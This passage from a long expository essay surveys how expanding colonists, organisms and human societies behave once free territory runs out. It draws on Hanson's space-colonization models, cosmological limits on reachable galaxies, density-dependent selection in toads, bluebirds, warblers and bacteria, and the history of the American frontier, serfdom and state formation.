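Hanson's models also cover colonists who have fallen behind. As before, G seeds from each colony survive the flight to the next region. Behind the leading edge, some of them reach an oasis that already has an owner. If Q is the chance that an arriving seed finds its oasis empty, each colony founds G × Q new colonies on average. At the edge, Q is 1. Farther back, where a fraction P of the oases have owners, Q is 1 − P for a seed that picks its target blindly and higher for a seed that can see which oases are free.

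In the earlier example, colonies at the edge that launch 1,024 seeds after 400 years advance at 16.7 percent of light speed. Where seven-eighths of the oases have owners and seeds choose blindly, eight seeds must survive instead of one. This shortens the flight from 100 light-years to 70 and cuts the speed of advance to 13 percent of light speed, so a lineage that falls behind tends to fall farther behind.

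Hanson expects later colonists to stay longer at each oasis and to send more seeds, more slowly and over shorter distances. He also expects them to settle for poorer oases, because the first arrivals took the best ones, and to devote more resources to watching for free oases, changing course in flight, fighting over newly settled oases and defending their own. So the shift from speed toward conflict and defense begins while plenty of empty space still lies ahead.

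Some colonists just behind the front would gamble, giving up a reliable medium speed for one that could turn out much faster or much slower, because only a lucky result could return them to the front. Others might cooperate. Hanson describes "threads" of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. A thread suffers from crowding only along its outer surface, and the threads that perform best slowly take over more of the front.

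In Hanson's 1998 model, there is an upper limit on the fraction of oases that colonists settle, even when crowding is heavy. Some seeds always die in flight, so an oasis where wealth grows too slowly isn't worth the trip.

### Who stays behind

If colonists cared only about the leading edge, the region behind it would empty again. They would use up whatever they could extract quickly, then launch their seeds to try to catch up with the edge. Hanson predicted this outcome in the 1998 paper, with few stragglers and vast unused resources. He suggested that a lone inhabited planet like Earth could survive in a region that colonists had crossed long ago.

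The 2008 chapter adds that a small departure from this behavior would fill the region with life. If a few colonists gave up on the race and stayed where they were, they could develop their oasis slowly, then send seeds to the deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that defense takes few enough resources for the first settlers to keep what they hold. Each type of colonist would then own a share of the region in proportion to both how common it was at the leading edge and how often it left settlers behind.

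For example, suppose 90 percent of the colonists at the edge are "runners", who leave settlers at 1 percent of the oases they reach. The other 10 percent are "keepers", who leave settlers at 50 percent. Runners then hold 0.9 percent of the region's oases and keepers hold 5 percent. If both spread into the deserted oases at the same rate, keepers end up with about 85 percent of the region, even though they were only 10 percent of the colonists at the edge.

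The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind, because doing so barely slows a lineage. In the earlier example, a colony that kept back the resources for one seed out of 1,024 would slow its lineage by about 0.01%. Its descendants would finish a crossing of the Milky Way, which takes roughly 600,000 years, about 56 years late. Hanson concludes that the habits that decide ownership could be somewhat arbitrary, depending on details of how colonists' behavior is encoded.

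Locusts could dominate the front of a race and still hold very little of the settled region, because they leave nobody behind to own what they take. However, they might have already burned the best resources there, and a long enough race could eliminate settlers with even a slight handicap. Hanson adds that local selection may eventually favor some kinds of settler over others, but does not analyze this.

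### The reachable universe

A civilization with no rivals would also run out of new galaxies eventually. The universe is expanding faster and faster because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds each group together, so distances within it don't grow.

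Because of this stretching, a traveler passes fewer and fewer galaxies as time goes on. Measured in today's distances, light that leaves Earth now will cover about 8 billion light-years in the next 12 billion years, about 4 billion in the 12 billion years after that, and then about 2 billion. In general, a traveler with speed v covers

distance = ∫ v / a(t) dt

where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today. Since a(t) ends up growing exponentially, the total distance is finite even if the journey lasts forever.

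Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that light leaving here today could reach at most 16.5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. Such counts depend on how small a galaxy one includes, and Armstrong and Sandberg's figure was 4.1 billion. Slower travelers could reach far fewer galaxies, because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a tenth of light speed, a civilization could reach only a thousandth as many. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, it might be unable to leave the Milky Way.

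The supply also shrinks without anyone claiming it, because cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies out of reach every year. According to Ord, a civilization that waited a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20 percent. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. Expansion alone therefore gives a civilization little reason to hurry, so the pressure to race has to come from rivals.

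### Territory that others may already hold

Those rivals might include other civilizations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and keep others from arising there. The paper estimates that these civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. If humanity's descendants also expand, they could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, well under 1 percent of the number Ord counts as reachable.

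The model has three parameters:

- A power, n, which describes how the chance of a grabby civilization arising grows with time. If evolution must get through several very unlikely steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. Earth's history suggests a value between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle estimate.
- The overall rate at which these civilizations arise. The model estimates this by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates when they start.
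- Their speed. Nobody has seen large altered regions in the sky. If grabby civilizations were slow, they would usually be visible long before they arrived, so Hanson and colleagues infer that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

The main argument for the model is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If advanced life must pass several hard steps to evolve, and planets can stay habitable for trillions of years, more than 99 percent of it should appear later than today. Grabby civilizations would explain humans' early appearance because they would eventually fill the universe, setting a deadline for other advanced life to arise.

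The estimates still depend heavily on a single example, humanity. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) treat the rate at which civilizations like ours arise as uncertain over more than 100 orders of magnitude. At the low end of that range, humanity's descendants would never meet another civilization.

Olson and Ord also reach a different conclusion about speed, favoring slower expansion. They use the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favors hypotheses on which more observers find themselves in our position. Slow expansion leaves more empty space for civilizations like ours to arise in, so under their main assumptions the rule multiplies the odds of each speed v by 1/v³. If 10 percent and 90 percent of light speed seemed equally likely beforehand, the slower speed would become 729 times as likely as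 the faster one. A survey of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would partly reverse this shift.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) assumes that the first civilization to reach a galaxy owns it, and that neighbors neither share nor fight. Under these assumptions, the border between two civilizations would be thin, with very few galaxies having two owners, because self-copying probes can fill a galaxy in less time than they take to fly between galaxies.

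In this model, faster travel can hurt a civilization that starts late. Suppose it sees a rival just beginning to expand 3 billion light-years away, and both can travel at 90 percent of light speed. By the time the light arrives, the rival has covered 90 percent of the distance between them. The latecomer gets the most territory if both sides' top speed is about 75 percent of light speed. By Olson's formula, it gets about a third less than that maximum at 90 percent, and less than a tenth of it at 99 percent. If it sees two such rivals at right angles in the sky and the top speed is above about 76 percent of light speed, it will run into one of them in every direction.

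Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after contact. Grabby civilizations might fight over territory or keep peaceful borders, and the estimates of when they meet would be the same.

### When groups of galaxies lose contact

Cosmic expansion will continue to separate galaxies after the last ones have owners. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel from the Milky Way's Local Group to any other group, even at the speed of light. Earlier studies gave 100 billion and 175 billion years. Ships limited to 2 percent of light speed would be unable to make the trip after about 80 billion years. The Local Group's roughly 55 galaxies will have merged into one by about 450 billion years from now.

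Contact becomes limited long before it ends. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, counts how many signals a new colony can exchange with its home galaxy, each sent only after the last one arrives. The journey out and every signal use up part of the distance that light could still travel, which is called R_max here and is about 16.6 billion light-years on Olson's figures. For a colony at distance R, founded by ships of speed v (as a fraction of light speed), the number of signals n satisfies

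R/v + nR = R_max

The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, NGC 300, is about 6 million light-years away and could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, could exchange about 70. Most of a fast-growing civilization could exchange no signals with its place of origin. If its ships travel at nearly the speed of light, any colony more than halfway to the limit of the civilization's expansion is founded too late for a signal to get back, and seven-eighths of the final volume lies beyond that halfway point.

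An agent that wanted resources only to benefit its home galaxy would have no reason to settle distant galaxies. Olson points out that expansion would continue if each galaxy's settlers had their own reasons for taking the next one, even if their values had changed along the way. The outermost territory would therefore go to agents that value expansion for reasons other than sending resources home.

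These limits also restrict which agents can compete after unclaimed resources run out. Two owners in different superclusters may have time to exchange only a few dozen messages, and Sandberg notes that a group that settles far enough away can put itself permanently beyond a rival's reach. Owners in the same group of galaxies have no such deadline and could go on trading with, persuading and attacking each other for trillions of years, while the smallest stars still burn.

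Here is an approximate timeline for an expansion that starts today:

| Time from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 600,000 years | Colonists making short flights, as in the earlier example, cross the Milky Way |
| 12 million years | Probes at half the speed of light reach NGC 300 |
| 200 million to 2 billion years | First meeting with another civilization, on the estimates of Hanson and colleagues |
| 30 billion years | Travelers have reached half the galaxies they can ever reach |
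| 60 billion years | They have reached 90 percent |
| 100 billion years | They have reached 99 percent |
| 150 billion years | Groups of galaxies lose all contact with each other |

The figures for 30, 60 and 100 billion years hold for any constant speed above about 2 percent of light speed, though slower travelers can reach fewer galaxies. The Milky Way would be full very early in this timeline. Settlers would finish filling the gaps behind the front only a little after the front crossed the galaxy, so the galaxy's owners would have no unclaimed resources left within it for well over 99.9 percent of the time before isolation.

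The later dates depend on how dark energy behaves. Cosmologists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets w at −1, meaning dark energy doesn't thin out as space expands. Ord's calculations use measurements published in 2015 and 2016, and put w within about 10 percent of −1. Newer measurements could move the dates, but they would change the overall picture only if they put w past one of two thresholds.

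If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so agents have much less time. If w is above −1/3, there is no limit to how many galaxies a traveler can reach. Evidence that dark energy is weakening would therefore remove the limit only if it implied that w will stay above −1/3 in the distant future. Ord argues that even then a civilization's share would probably be finite, because the civilization would eventually meet others on every side, and most matter might decay before anyone reached it.

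### What could reopen a frontier

A frontier is closed only for resources that agents know how to use. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up about 98 percent of all matter, according to Ord, and nobody knows how to use either. A technology for using them would create a new frontier between settled galaxies, and speed would matter again. Dark energy would be an even larger resource, because its total amount grows as space expands. Hanson's model rules out such discoveries by assuming technological maturity, meaning that technology has stopped improving.

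Owners can also abandon territory. For example, the first colonists of the deserted oases behind Hanson's front took what they could use quickly and left the rest. The nearest settlers have the best chance of claiming these oases, which favors agents already nearby over those that can cross long distances fast. Such openings are small and would close again quickly.

A third possibility is to get more energy from the same matter. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so an owner that fed its stars to black holes could get more than 50 times as much energy from them. That would raise the owner's share of total output only until its rivals learned to do the same.

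Waiting could have a much larger effect. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The universe is cooling, and Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy could support about a trillion times as much computation as it can today. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic put the possible gain as high as a factor of 10³⁰. They suggest that an early civilization would expand to secure raw materials, then wait.

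Other researchers have questioned this strategy, and Ord warns that reliable computers may be impossible to build at such low temperatures. If it works, it favors owners that wait over those that use their energy early. But the owners that wait must protect a huge store of unused energy for hundreds of billions of years from neighbors that have no unclaimed stars left to take.

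## How living things change when their range fills up

Biologists have observed toads, birds and bacteria spreading into empty territory and running out of room, a process no one can observe across a galaxy. Traits that help an organism in a sparse population may not help it in a crowded one. Biologists call the resulting change in which traits succeed density-dependent selection.

### Two types in one habitat

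The simplest model gives each type of organism two numbers. One is r, its growth rate when nothing limits it. The other is K, its carrying capacity, the population at which its growth stops. If N is the combined population of all types, then

growth rate per head = r (1 − N/K)

This is logistic growth. Suppose a fast type with an r of 1.0 and a K of 100 shares a habitat with a crowding-tolerant type that has an r of 0.5 and a K of 120:

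| Combined population | Growth rate of the fast type | Growth rate of the tolerant type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 110 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 120 | −0.20 | 0 |

At a population of 10, the fast type grows about twice as fast as the tolerant type. At 110, the fast type shrinks by 0.10 per unit of time, while the tolerant type still grows at about 0.04. The tolerant type starts to outgrow the fast type at a population of 86, when both are still growing and the habitat still has room.

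If the habitat starts with one individual of each type, the fast type makes up 88 percent of the population when it loses its advantage, at around time 6. The tolerant type doesn't become as common as the fast type until about time 28, and the fast type falls below 1 percent at about time 57.

If both types instead have a K of 120 and nothing else changes, the fast type again pulls ahead, but both growth rates reach zero together. The population settles at about 110 of the fast type and 10 of the slow one, and stays there. These two cases match the two hypotheses about what happens after unclaimed resources run out. Selection starts to favor a different type if fast growth has a disadvantage that persists in a crowd. Otherwise, selection stops and each type permanently keeps the share it had when growth ended.

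### What r and K leave out

The ecologist Robert MacArthur argued in 1962 that r, a population's maximum growth rate, measures success when nothing limits the population, and that K, the number of individuals its environment can support, measures success when growth is limited. MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson later suggested that traits that raise one tend to lower the other. Travis, Bassar and colleagues explain in *Density-Dependent Selection* (2023) that this trade-off holds only under specific conditions, though many ecologists took it to be universal.

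One type of animal can do better than another in both sparse and crowded conditions. Travis and colleagues show this by working out r and K for an animal that lives on a renewable food supply. A lower death rate or more efficient conversion of food into offspring can raise both. Only a change in feeding rate can raise one and lower the other, because fast feeders multiply quickly but also deplete their food.

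Crowding also doesn't always select for a larger population. A mutant that turns food into offspring more efficiently will displace its rivals and raise the total. But a mutant that is better at finding food may win by eating the supply down until the others can't replace themselves. The remaining food may then support fewer animals than before. The winner is the type that can persist on the scarcest food or, where predators limit the population, among the most predators.

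A list of traits that the ecologist Eric Pianka published in 1970 also weakened the scheme. Pianka associated small bodies, early maturity and many offspring with high r, and the opposites with high K. *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* (Nettle and Frankenhuis, 2020) reports that Pianka first drew up the list for an undergraduate class and didn't derive it from a formal model, and that breeding experiments failed to support the theory's predictions. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* points out that small, fast-developing animals can also evolve in stable populations, for example if mortality is high and crowding mainly kills the young.

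The theory of r- and K-selection dominated its field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, but opinion had changed completely by the early 1980s, according to Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*. Biologists turned to models that track births and deaths at each age and are fitted to a particular organism. They kept the idea that crowding changes what selection favors, though the field evidence for it is thinner than one might expect. *Evolution in Population Parameters* notes that crowding plainly affects survival and reproduction, but researchers have much less often shown it changing which type does best.

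### Toads at the front

Australia imported cane toads from Hawai'i in 1935 to control crop pests. The toads spread west across the tropics, at first by less than 15 kilometers a year and eventually by more than 50. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. Toads in French Guiana, part of their native range, moved little. Across tropical Australia, the average distance a toad moved each day rose from about 20 meters to about 200 at the invasion front.

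Without the toads from French Guiana, the same pattern could mean that toads had slowed down in the places they settled long ago. Studies of offspring raised in captivity found that toads partly inherit their tendency to travel, so the change is more than a response to local terrain. The toads seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter each day and later begun to travel farther each night.

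Fast toads did not evolve everywhere. In Hawai'i the toads had little empty habitat to move into, and dry ground made long trips risky. Along Australia's cooler east coast, the front moved south by less than 10 kilometers a year, and the toads there still cover short distances. Selection seems to favor speed only where the frontier is long, continuous and easy to cross.

Toads at the front are so fast partly because slow toads never get there. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this spatial sorting. They compare it to a race between rowboats with randomly chosen crews. The leading boats tend to have the best rowers. If the race stops now and then so that boats close to each other can swap rowers, some of the leading boats get even better crews. In the same way, the fastest toads breed with each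 other because no others are nearby, and some of their offspring combine one parent's endurance with the other's habit of traveling in a straight line.

Sorting can work even if fast animals leave no more offspring than slow ones. In a simulation where the two had equal reproductive success, animals did not evolve to move faster over 500 generations in a stable range. After 100 generations of expansion, however, genes for travel had become common at the front. Sorting can also spread harmful traits. Toads built for long-distance travel suffer more spinal injuries, and highly mobile toads die at a higher rate. But toads at the front may also benefit from having fewer competitors, and Shine and colleagues did not have enough data to tell how much of the change came from sorting alone.

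Sorting usually speeds up an invasion, but a particular invasion can still end up slow. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* reports an experiment that isolated the effect of sorting by comparing normal invasions with "shuffled" ones, in which sorting could not build up. After 10 generations, the normal invasions had spread 8.9 percent farther on average. Their speeds also varied about 41 times as much from one invasion to the next, and the two slowest invasions overall were normal ones.

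Changes behind the front of an expansion may matter as much as changes at the front. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015) ran six expansions in the laboratory. By the end, organisms at the margin moved 30 percent faster than at the start, while those in the long-settled core moved 60 percent slower.

### When the front has passed

Western bluebird populations became less aggressive within a few generations of colonizing new areas. Renée Duckworth and Alexander Badyaev reported in 2007 that the birds that traveled to new areas were also the aggressive ones, a combination that helped the species expand rapidly. Nest sites are scarce, so new areas soon filled up. Less aggressive birds, which traveled less and put more effort into caring for their young, then became more common.

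Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016), in *After the games are over*, used a model to ask when such a reversal should happen. Two types start in equal numbers at one end of an empty strip of habitat. The fast type has a 20 percent larger dispersal coefficient, a measure of how quickly a population spreads out, so its front advances about 10 percent faster by the standard formula for a spreading population.

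If its speed brings no disadvantage, the fast type claims most of the distant ground first. It keeps this lead because growth stops once the strip is full. Movement between neighboring areas gradually evens out the mix, but the slow type still ends up with less than its original half of the whole population. It loses more if the strip is longer or the difference in speed is larger.

When the fast type has a handicap, the outcome depends on when that handicap applies. Perkins and colleagues first made the fast type's growth rate 20 percent lower. This helped the slow type only modestly, because a lower growth rate stops mattering once growth stops. They then made the fast type 10 percent worse at coping with crowding. This handicap was smaller, but it continued after the strip was full, and the slow type eventually took over everywhere.

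Perkins and colleagues infer that being fast is a disadvantage for bluebirds and toads in crowded areas. In the model, if speed has no disadvantage, sorting can at most return the slow type to its original share, and only if the population never stops growing. A larger recovery therefore implies that speed is a disadvantage in a crowd. Consistent with this, toads at the front breed less often than toads farther back. However, the model leaves out chance, and its final outcome could take a very long time to arrive. Years after settling an area, many species still show differences between the front and the core.

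### Waiting for a territory

A full habitat can also change how animals behave without changing which types are common. The best example is the Seychelles warbler, a small insect-eating bird. In the 1960s fewer than 30 were left, all on the 29-hectare island of Cousin. The population recovered under protection and has held steady at about 320 since 1982. According to *The impact of conservation-driven translocations on blood parasite prevalence*, conservationists moved 29 birds to the island of Aride in 1988 and 29 to Cousine in 1990.

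The biologist Jan Komdeur found that the birds on the new islands bred on their own at first, when there was plenty of room. Once the good territories had filled up, young birds began to stay with their parents and help raise later chicks, even though poorer ground was still available. The initial lack of helpers is unlikely to reflect an unusual group of founders, because the conservationists had caught them at random across Cousin, avoiding only birds that were very old or in poor condition. The change also came too quickly for selection to be a good explanation, so the birds were probably responding to how much good land was free.

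Cousin is an example of what happens in the long run when an island fills up. *Causes and consequences of divorce in a long‐lived socially monogamous bird* reports about 320 birds on about 115 territories. With one breeding pair on each, some 90 birds have no territory of their own. Around half the territories include at least one such adult. According to *Delayed dispersal and the costs and benefits of different routes*, these birds can inherit a breeding position, move into a neighboring territory or make short trips to look for a vacancy.

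*Extra-pair parentage and personality in a cooperatively breeding bird* notes that birds waiting on another's territory often, but not always, help raise the chicks, and that a female's decision to help depends on whether the female that raised her is still there. Some females also lay their own egg in the breeding female's nest. Waiting can therefore let a bird help relatives, gain a territory later and sometimes use the owner's resources now.

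### First arrivals and luck

In many species, the descendants of the first arrivals still occupy a place long afterward, even though others could have followed. *Founder takes all*, by Waters, Fraser and Hewitt, describes the same pattern in the spread of species after the ice ages, the settlement of island chains and the human expansion out of Africa. One explanation it gives is high-density blocking, in which the first arrivals multiply until they fill the available space, leaving later ones almost no room to breed.

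Newcomers can fail in this way without being inferior. Suppose one newcomer joins 1,000 residents on a full island and survives and breeds exactly as well as they do. The chance that its descendants will eventually make up the whole population is about 1 in 1,000. If it had arrived when there was only one founder, the chance would have been 1 in 2. But the first arrivals keep their advantage only while their population survives. Waters and colleagues suggest that some of today's dramatic shifts in species' ranges happen because humans have wiped out the populations that were blocking them.

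If the first arrivals keep their ground, who arrives first matters a great deal, and that can depend on luck. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the color of a fluorescent protein. They placed a drop containing about a million cells on a plate of food and watched the colony grow for four days. The middle stayed speckled with both colors, but the outer part separated into a few large wedges, each a single color. Bacteria from the wedges grew no better than the original strains.

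Chance could have a large effect even in such a large population because only the few cells within about 70 micrometers of the edge, roughly the width of a human hair, passed their genes on to the next layer. If one color happened to fall slightly behind somewhere along the edge, its neighbors closed in front of it and cut it off. The pattern behind the edge then stayed fixed because these bacteria could not move.

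Geneticists call this gene surfing, because a gene near the edge can ride the expansion and become common over a wide area. In another colony that began with 95 percent of one color and 5 percent of the other, two patches of the rarer color grew into wedges that reached the final edge. Harmful genes can surf too. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial evolution in spatially structured populations, reports that ten times as many mutations reach high frequency in an expanding colony as in one that grows evenly.

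Luck matters less as a colony's edge gets longer. In a round colony, the edge eventually lengthens faster than the boundaries between wedges wander, so the boundaries stop colliding and the remaining wedges survive. Hallatschek and colleagues estimate that the number of surviving wedges depends on the radius of the original drop, raised to the power of about 0.35, rather than on how many cells the drop contained, so doubling the radius would produce only about 27 percent more wedges. Yeast colonies kept many more wedges than bacterial colonies because their boundaries were straighter and collided less often.

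### Where the comparison with planning agents fails

The slow type recovers behind the front only because animals can't change much. Duckworth and Kruuk (2009), in *Evolution of Genetic Integration between Dispersal and Colonization Ability in a Bird*, found that aggression and the tendency to travel are genetically linked in bluebirds, and that individuals can adjust their aggression only slightly. An agent that plans could expand quickly while territory was free, then change itself to defend what it held, much as a warbler changes its behavior when the island fills, but with far more options. The fast type would then keep its territory, as in the example where both types had the same K. Slower agents could expect to replace it only if it was unable or unwilling to change.

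Spatial sorting also works differently without interbreeding. If agents copied themselves exactly, the fastest original design would still end up in front, but no faster design would emerge from mixing the leaders. Agents that allowed changes to their design could do much better than toads, because they could deliberately combine the best features of several designs and send the result by signal to colonies that had fallen behind.

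Exact copying would also prevent harmful mutations from surfing, but chance would still affect who arrives first. If an agent's values barely slow its probes, as Shulman argues, they are much like the colors of Hallatschek's bacteria. Chance could then give one set of values a large territory and eliminate another that was just as competitive. Unlike bacteria, an agent that plans ahead could reduce this risk by sending several probes to each target.

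The advantage of arriving first is the hardest part of the biology to apply to advanced agents. A bird that reaches a full island usually comes alone and by accident, while a planning agent could wait until it had enough force to take the territory, or look for a way to get it without a fight. Residents could also plan, and prepare for attacks that no bird would foresee. But bacteria and warblers keep newcomers out partly just by using up the food and space, and residents that saved their energy for a colder universe would lose that protection.

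## What human societies did when free land ran out

Unlike toads and warblers, people can see that free land is running out and act before it is gone. Some of the best evidence of this comes from the American West. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres of government land and own it after living on it and farming it for five years. The land was free only from the settlers' point of view, because Native Americans had lived on it until war, treaties and forced removal drove them out.

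### The price of arriving first

Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argued that when land goes to whoever arrives first, settlers use up its value by arriving too early. Suppose farming a remote plot would just break even in 1880. As railroads and towns get closer, the result improves by $10 each year, from a $100 loss in 1870 to a $10 loss in 1879 and a $10 profit in 1881. At 10 percent interest, the right to farm the plot from 1880 onward is worth $1,100 in that year. If the government auctioned the plot, the winner would pay up to $1,100 and leave the land empty until 1880.

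If the land is free to the first arrival, a settler who waits until 1880, when farming it stops losing money, will find it taken. Someone will come in 1879 and accept a $10 loss, so someone else will come in 1878, and the date keeps moving back until it reaches 1870. A settler who arrives then loses $100 in the first year, $90 in the second and so on. With interest, those losses add up to exactly $1,100 by 1880, which is what the land is worth by then, so the winner gains nothing from getting it free. In Wei Dai's model of two players competing for a galaxy, the race used up half the value of the prize. Here many settlers compete for each plot, and the race uses up the land's entire value.

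The entire value disappears only if the settlers are alike. Early economic models assumed they were, but *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that later theory and evidence showed that some of the value survives. Suppose one settler could earn $20 a year more from this plot than anyone else could. That settler would need to arrive only just ahead of the others, in 1870, and would keep about 43 percent of what the plot would have been worth to them without a race.

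Auctions can prevent the race only if the government controls who occupies the land. The US government tried them, but according to course notes by the economist Jim Whitney, squatters scared off other bidders and got the land at the minimum price. In Oklahoma in 1889, officials instead set a starting time of noon on April 22. About 50,000 people waited at the border, then rushed for nearly 2 million acres. Nobody had to farm at a loss for ten years, but fast horses became valuable, and some people sneaked in early.

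The economist Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that homesteaders helped the United States hold land that others claimed, above all Native Americans. If so, early settlement had a use that the arithmetic leaves out, and the settlers' losses were partly a defense cost that the government passed on to them.

*Original Assignment of Private Property*, a chapter in an encyclopedia of law and economics, distinguishes possession of a resource's stock from possession of its flow. A race for land ends once someone has a secure claim, because the owner of a field can expect all its future harvests. In an open fishery, fishers own only what they catch, so the race starts again every season.

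### When people can't leave

Free land gives people somewhere to go if they lose a war or dislike their ruler. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that the first states arose where people had lost this option. In much of the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest and stay independent. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. Once they had settled all the good land, a defeated village could keep its fields only by submitting to the winners and paying tribute. Villages were combined into chiefdoms this way, and chiefdoms conquered one another to form kingdoms.

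Carneiro called being hemmed in like this circumscription, and thought that neighbors could cause it as well as mountains. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages in the middle of the territory, with other villages on every side, were larger than those at the edge and had more powerful headmen. In 1978 Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC; it now has about 200 countries.

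The theory has exceptions in both directions. Farmers in the highland valleys of New Guinea lived close together, had little room to move and fought often, but formed no states before colonial rule. The kingdom of Kongo arose in central Africa where land was plentiful and people were scarce, and its rulers gathered captives around the capital. Conquest may not explain even the early states of southern Iraq. In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied places there that lost their water when a river changed course. Land without water was less worth seizing, yet these places were more likely to form governments, which built canals. This fits the theory that people accept a ruler because they need someone to organize shared work.

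The Nieboer-Domar hypothesis holds that landowners profit from forced labor when land is free, but can profit more from hired labor once all the land is owned and workers are plentiful. The ethnologist Herman Nieboer proposed it in 1900, and the economist Evsey Domar developed it in 1970. Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks of grain a year, whether on free land or a landowner's. While free land remains, the family won't work for less than 10 sacks, so a landowner can't profit by hiring it. A landowner who forces the family to stay, feeds it 5 sacks and spends 2 on guards keeps 3. Once all the land has owners and so many people need work that the family will accept 6 sacks, the landowner can hire it without guards and keep 4.

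Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off others' work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. His main example was Russia, where conquests to the south and east opened new land in the sixteenth century and peasants began leaving the old estates. The government restricted their movement in stages, and the law code of 1649 bound them to the estates permanently.

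Medieval England was a problem for Domar's hypothesis that plentiful land and scarce labor encourage serfdom, as Domar himself recognized. The Black Death killed at least a third of the population in the mid-fourteenth century, leaving plenty of land and few workers. Landowners tried to hold down wages and stop workers from moving, but serfdom still declined. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered an explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). When workers are scarce, forcing them to work is more profitable, but they also have better places to escape to. Either effect can be stronger.

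A shortage of free land doesn't necessarily end slavery either. Sugar estates covered most of Barbados by the late seventeenth century, but slavery continued there until Britain abolished it in the 1830s. Events after abolition support the hypothesis better. Freed people in Barbados could find little land of their own, and most kept working for the estates. In Trinidad and British Guiana, which had a lot of empty land, many left the estates, and planters brought in about 380,000 workers from India under long-term contracts.

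In both theories, closure most hurts people without secure land. Carneiro's villagers have to obey whoever defeats them, and Domar's laborers have to accept whatever wage the owners offer. Neither theory implies that one secure owner will gain relative to another. In the example with 100 plots, A and B both own land when the region fills up, so neither has to work for the other.

### A frontier culture after the frontier

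The superintendent of the 1890 US census reported that the country no longer had a continuous frontier line. In 1893, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land had made Americans individualistic, democratic and suspicious of government control. If Turner was right, the closing of the frontier removed what had produced these traits, and the places that had been on the frontier longest should show whether the traits survived.

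The economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tested this in *Frontier Culture* (2020). They used census records from 1790 to 1890 to trace the line where settlement thinned to two people per square mile. They counted a county as on the frontier while it was within about 100 kilometers of that line and had fewer than six people per square mile, and they called the number of years it spent there its total frontier experience. They compared about 2,000 counties, mostly with others in the same state, and adjusted for climate, terrain, soil and distance from water.

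Nobody surveyed nineteenth-century settlers about individualism, so the economists used the names settlers gave their children. Parents who want a child to stand out tend to avoid common names, and unusual names were more frequent on the frontier. For recent decades, the economists used surveys, tax rates and votes. Each extra decade a county had spent on the frontier was associated with a Republican vote share about 2 percentage points higher in presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, and with property tax rates about 3 percent lower. Residents of counties with more frontier experience also favored less government spending on the poor. In *Rugged Individualism and Collective Inaction During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the same economists found less social distancing in these counties.

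Counties that stayed on the frontier longer might have differed in some other way that also affects politics today. To address this, the economists used the pace of immigration to the whole country. When many immigrants arrived, settlement moved west quickly and frontier counties filled up sooner. Emigration depended partly on the weather in Europe, which had nothing to do with the character of any particular American county. Estimates based on this variation also linked longer frontier experience to individualism.

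Parents who later moved to the frontier were choosing rarer names even before they left, so the frontier attracted people who were already more individualistic, much as fast toads collect at the edge of an invasion. But these parents also gave rarer names to children born after the move than to those children's older siblings. Selective migration can't explain a difference between children of the same parents, so life on the frontier probably changed what those parents wanted.

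Historians objected strongly to the study. *On the Frontier Thesis*, a commentary on the dispute, describes Turner's thesis as famous but outdated. The census left out most Native Americans, so many people could have lived on land that looks nearly empty in the data. Names are also an indirect measure of individualism, since parents may choose an unusual one for other reasons.

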